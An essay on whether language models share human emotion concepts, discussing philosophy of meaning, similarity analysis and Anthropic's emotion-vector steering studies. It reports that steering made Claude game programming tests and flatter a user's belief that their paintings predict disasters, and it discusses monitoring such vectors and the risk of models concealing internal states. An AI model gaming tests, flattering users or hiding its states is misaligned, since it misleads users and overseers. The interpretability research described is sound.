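The philosopher Paul Churchland holds that a concept's meaning lies in its position among other concepts. *Neurosemantics* (Churchland, 2007) describes concepts as points, regions or paths in spaces of neural activity. In one example, a space of faces has dimensions for features such as nose width, and faces that look alike are close together. On this view, a model that arranged its representations of emotions exactly as people do would have the same emotion concepts.

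Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that the view that concepts are similar when they have similar positions in a space assumes what it should explain. Your concept and mine can have similar positions only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. To check that, we would already need a way to tell when two things have the same meaning.

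Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied with essentially the method that neuroscientists named RSA ten years later. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same things if the distances among the points are the same in both spaces. This comparison doesn't require interpreting the dimensions, and the two spaces can have different numbers of them.

They tested this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways. One encoding gave the light's intensity at 12 wavelengths as decimals, and another gave the same intensities in binary digits. When two networks used the same encoding, their internal distances correlated above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were still above 0.8, except that they were somewhat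 lower when one network's encoding gave only each sample's serial number. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 internal units correlated at 0.93 on average if they shared an encoding.

These results answer the objection that brains with different numbers of neurons can't be compared. They are weaker evidence that different systems arrive at the same concepts on their own, because every network learned the same five labels. To learn them, a network must separate the five groups, and that separation alone can produce a high correlation. In the second experiment, networks that received light readings correlated at only about 0.3 with networks that received serial numbers, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

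Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argued that the reply confuses two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as nose width. A method for comparing neural spaces can't be used to compare meanings unless someone also shows that similar brain states have similar meanings.

They add that two people can agree on every dimension they share and still have different concepts. For instance, both might place rocks in the same position for hardness, colour and weight, while one of them also believes that rocks are alive. Similarly, a perfect match on people's ratings of how similar emotions are could miss part of what they know about fear, if that part doesn't affect the ratings.

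Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity can account for meaning at all. A landscape with a tiger may be very similar to the same landscape without one, but the difference matters greatly to anyone there. Likewise, a model could place consent close to acquiescence, as people might, and still fail to distinguish them when the distinction is crucial.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later objection by Calvo Garzón. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so their patterns of activity for "grandmother" should differ greatly, yet both understand the word. If meaning depended on everything a person associates with a concept, hardly any two people would share the same concept. Most defenders of similarity-based accounts reject some of the standard assumptions about meaning that these objections rely on, and the encyclopedia leaves the question open.

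### What structure leaves open

Laakso and Cottrell's method needs labels. They could compare two networks because they knew which colour sample produced each point. An argument from 1928 helps explain why the labels matter so much.

Bertrand Russell proposed that we know only the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things or relations are. In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman recount the mathematician M. H. A. Newman's objection that any collection with the right number of things has whatever structure you choose, because some relation with that pattern always exists among them.

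For example, the structure might be four things, one of which is linked to each of the other three. Any four objects can be named a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" then links the first object to each of the others and creates no other links. So if we know nothing about the relation, the claim that four things have this structure tells us only that there are four of them.

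Philosophers still dispute how serious Newman's objection is. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell's view and finds that only one of them reduces structural knowledge to a claim about numbers. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) argues that the objection fails to show that structural claims are uninformative.

RSA avoids the extreme result because researchers choose the relation in advance (the distance between activity vectors) and match the items by name. A comparison can therefore fail, and many do. But both choices use information from outside the geometry. In the four-emotion example, swapping happy with angry and calm with sad reverses valence but leaves every distance the same, so without labels the matrix doesn't show which emotions are pleasant.

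A long list of emotions is less likely to be symmetrical than a short one, so only one labelling may fit it well. Even then, a good fit shows that two patterns correspond, and that correspondence may have nothing to do with how the system works.

### Structure that a system uses

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams points out that distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain would not represent asteroids. According to the theories he considers, a matching structure represents something only if the system uses the structure and the match helps explain why the system succeeds at a task. A rat's map of its surroundings meets both conditions if the rat uses the map to find its way and gets lost when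 the map is wrong.

A language model's geometry could also match human concepts because the model has learned how people use words, which is a more likely explanation than coincidence. Earlier research found a modest but significant match between models' vectors for colour words and the colours themselves. Williams points out that the models may be using the statistics of how people write about colours, which happen to mirror how colours look. The same could be true of emotions. People write about fear and anxiety in similar ways, so a model that represented only how people use the two words would also place them close together.

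To show that a model uses a relation between vectors, researchers have to change the relation and watch the output. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that comes close to this. They extracted the vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw", then added it in other contexts. A model about to output "China" often output "Beijing" instead. Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so it is only part of how the model finds capitals.

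Whether the model represents capitals or only text about capitals also depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard about it. "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer to "What is the capital of Poland?" but still the best prediction of what people write. Williams argues that a model's training determines which standard applies. Early training rewards likely text, while later training often rewards answers that human judges prefer, which makes a stronger case that the tuned model represents the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise concludes that the content of a state depends partly on what the system is set up to do with it.

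### From a match to a mechanism

A system could use a human-like structure and still work differently from a brain. On Grujičić's account, an image network can explain how people recognise objects only if its parts, and the causal relations between them, correspond to those of the brain's mechanism.

RSA can't establish this because different distance measures correspond to different mechanisms. Euclidean distance depends on the overall strength of a pattern, but correlation distance does not. If the next stage of processing responds only to the relative activity of the units, it will respond the same way to weak and strong versions of a pattern, but not if it responds to overall strength. The right measure therefore depends on how the next stage works, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Grujičić adds that modellers build these networks with little theoretical guidance, so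 many different mechanisms remain possible.

Interventions can narrow the possibilities. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari discuss a study in which Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that drove chosen sites in macaque V4, a visual area, beyond the highest activity that natural images had produced there. Grujičić and Illari count this as progress in prediction and control, but conclude that it does not yet explain object recognition, because the evidence is contradictory about which parts carry out which operations.

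### Steering and the causal role of emotion vectors

Anthropic's steering experiments are also interventions, and they bear on the third claim, that a concept plays the same role in a model's behaviour as in a person's. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between the activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A higher score means that Claude chose the activity more often.

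They then measured how strongly each emotion vector was activated while Claude processed each activity's description. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. These correlations could arise without the vectors having any influence. A description of fraud might activate "hostile" because fraud harms people, while Claude avoids fraud for a separate reason, such as its training to refuse harmful requests.

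The researchers added one emotion vector at a time to the model's activations on half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. The descriptions stayed the same, so the added vector must have caused any consistent change. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time against a given rival would win about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one.

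The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The size of the shift each vector caused correlated at 0.85 with that vector's earlier correlation with Claude's preferences. If steering had merely disrupted the model, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

None of this depends on geometry, since the researchers could have calculated the 0.85 without measuring the distance between any two emotions or using any human data. The steering vectors for values also showed that a vector can change behaviour without having a human-like relation to the others.

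However, the 35 vectors differ mainly along a valence axis, so they are not 35 independent tests. Pleasant vectors may raise preferences and unpleasant ones lower them just because each contains some of that axis. Researchers could remove the valence axis from every vector and repeat the experiment to see whether anything else about an emotion affects preferences.

The steering was also strong. Each added vector was half as long as the model's average activity vector, while some of Anthropic's steered examples of cheating and flattery used vectors a twentieth or a tenth as long as the average. The experiment therefore shows that the vectors can change stated preferences, but not how much they do so in ordinary use.

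Other experiments in the same study measured behaviour instead of stated preferences. Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Adding the "loving" vector made it more likely to flatter users. In one case, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested coincidence and proposed a test, but when steered towards "loving" it praised the user's "extraordinary intuition".

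Sofroniew and colleagues say these effects match what we would intuitively expect of people, but they did not test any people. Some of the results may not match how people behave. Steering Claude towards either "afraid" or "angry" made it harsher, although fear in people more often leads to retreat than to attack. To test the third claim properly, researchers would need to make people mildly afraid or angry, give them the same choices as the steered model, and compare how the choices change in each case.

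To test whether the model uses the arrangement of its emotion vectors, researchers would need a different intervention. They could move the vectors for fear and anger closer together, keep their other relations the same, and see whether the model began to confuse the two emotions.

### Knowing about cruelty and being cruel

The fourth claim, that a model holds a value or has an emotion, needs a different kind of evidence, because people with opposite values can share the same concepts. A nurse who wants to avoid humiliating a patient and a bully who wants to humiliate a classmate both need to know which remarks would be humiliating.

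Suppose that both rate the cruelty of three remarks at 1, 5 and 9. Each then chooses the remark with the highest value of

preference = w × cruelty

where w is −1 for the nurse and +1 for the bully. The nurse chooses the first remark and the bully the third, but the distances between the remarks are 4, 4 and 8 for both. The similarity matrix contains their knowledge of cruelty and leaves out w. It could reveal the difference only if the items included something like "what I would do".

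Anthropic's data include a milder case of this. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished Claude with its base model and found that the emotion vectors were similarly active in both, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The two models' preferences were also similar overall, but the finished model had a consistently weaker preference for unsafe and misaligned tasks. Later training can therefore change a model's choices while leaving much of its emotional representation intact.

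Researchers would have to study a model's choices to show that it holds a value such as honesty. They could test whether it tells the truth when a lie would earn a higher score, when nobody has mentioned honesty, and when it has no reason to think anyone will check. A model would need an excellent concept of honesty to lie well, so failing these tests would not show that it lacked the concept.

### Functional emotions and feelings

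Anthropic limits its own claim about emotions. The same "afraid" vector is active whether the frightened person is the user, a character in a story or the assistant, so its activity alone doesn't show that Claude is afraid. A human emotion belongs to one person and involves changes in heart rate and hormones that a language model can't have.

Human emotions also last. Someone who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Claude's vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a more lasting signal by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or did not mention their emotions. Its accuracy in identifying the right emotion out of 15 ranged from 39 to 83 per cent, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents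 it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form this method misses, or the model might retrieve the emotion from the earlier text whenever it becomes relevant.

The researchers think the human-like geometry probably comes from training on human writing. They interpret their results as evidence that Claude represents emotion concepts and acts on them, but not as evidence that it feels anything.

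In *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, an essay in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to talk of a laptop's memory. A laptop stores and retrieves information, but nobody thinks it experiences remembering. Rust would prefer another word for what Claude has, though she admits it's hard to find a better one. She also concludes that something like emotion can exist without feelings, because there is no evidence that Claude has them. That conclusion goes further than the study allows, because Anthropic didn't test for feelings, and we can infer little either way from the lack of evidence.

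Rust expects models to help scientists work out what emotions are for, because researchers can change a model's internal states in ways that would be impractical or unethical in people. But in *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional processing in a language model can teach us about brains, and sees more promise in the methods of analysis.

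### How a human-like arrangement could help

Human-like concepts may be useful even if they don't amount to values or feelings. One possible benefit is that a model could learn people's values from fewer examples. Suppose that a learner knows that comforting a child is good (+1) and mocking a child is bad (−1), and has to judge whether to return a lost wallet. It predicts a rating by averaging the ratings it knows, weighted by similarity:

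predicted rating = Σ sᵢyᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here yᵢ is the rating of a known act and sᵢ is its similarity to the new one. If the learner groups acts roughly as people do, returning the wallet might have a similarity of 0.8 to comforting and 0.2 to mocking. The prediction is then 0.6, so the learner correctly predicts that the act is good. A learner that groups acts by topic would treat returning the wallet as equally unlike the other two acts, because both involve children. Its prediction would be 0, which favors neither good nor bad.

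But the same similarities help a learner pick up the opposite values. If a trainer reversed the two ratings, the first learner would predict −0.6 and learn to disapprove of returning wallets just as quickly. The model learns its values from the examples, and the geometry affects how far each one generalises. To measure the benefit in practice, researchers could give the same few moral judgments to learners that differ only in their geometry and compare their errors on new cases.

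Emotion vectors could also help developers monitor models. In one of Anthropic's examples, steering towards desperation led Claude to cheat without visible emotion in its text. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest watching for extreme activity in such vectors while a model is in use, and responding with closer checks or human review. For this kind of monitoring, a vector must predict behaviour, but it doesn't need human-like neighbours. The researchers also warn against simply training models not to express negative emotions, because a model might learn to conceal the underlying states.

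### What a mismatch would show

A low similarity score is evidence against a human-like arrangement only if the human data are reliable, the people and the model compared the items in the same respect, and the analysis could have detected a match.

Even then, a mismatch is weak evidence about how the model uses its concepts or whether it feels anything. People with red-green colour blindness see red and green as more alike than others do, but this doesn't show that they have no experience of colour. Similarly, neither an unusual arrangement of emotion concepts nor a human-like one would show whether a model has emotions. A mismatch may be an improvement when the human arrangement reflects a prejudice.

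A mismatch is most useful when it predicts a particular error. If a model placed flattery closer to kindness than people do, developers could predict that steering it towards kindness would also increase flattery, then test this. Claude's "loving" vector does increase flattery, but affection can lead people to flatter too. To find out whether Claude's concepts are unusual, researchers would need to measure how close affection and flattery are for both Claude and people.
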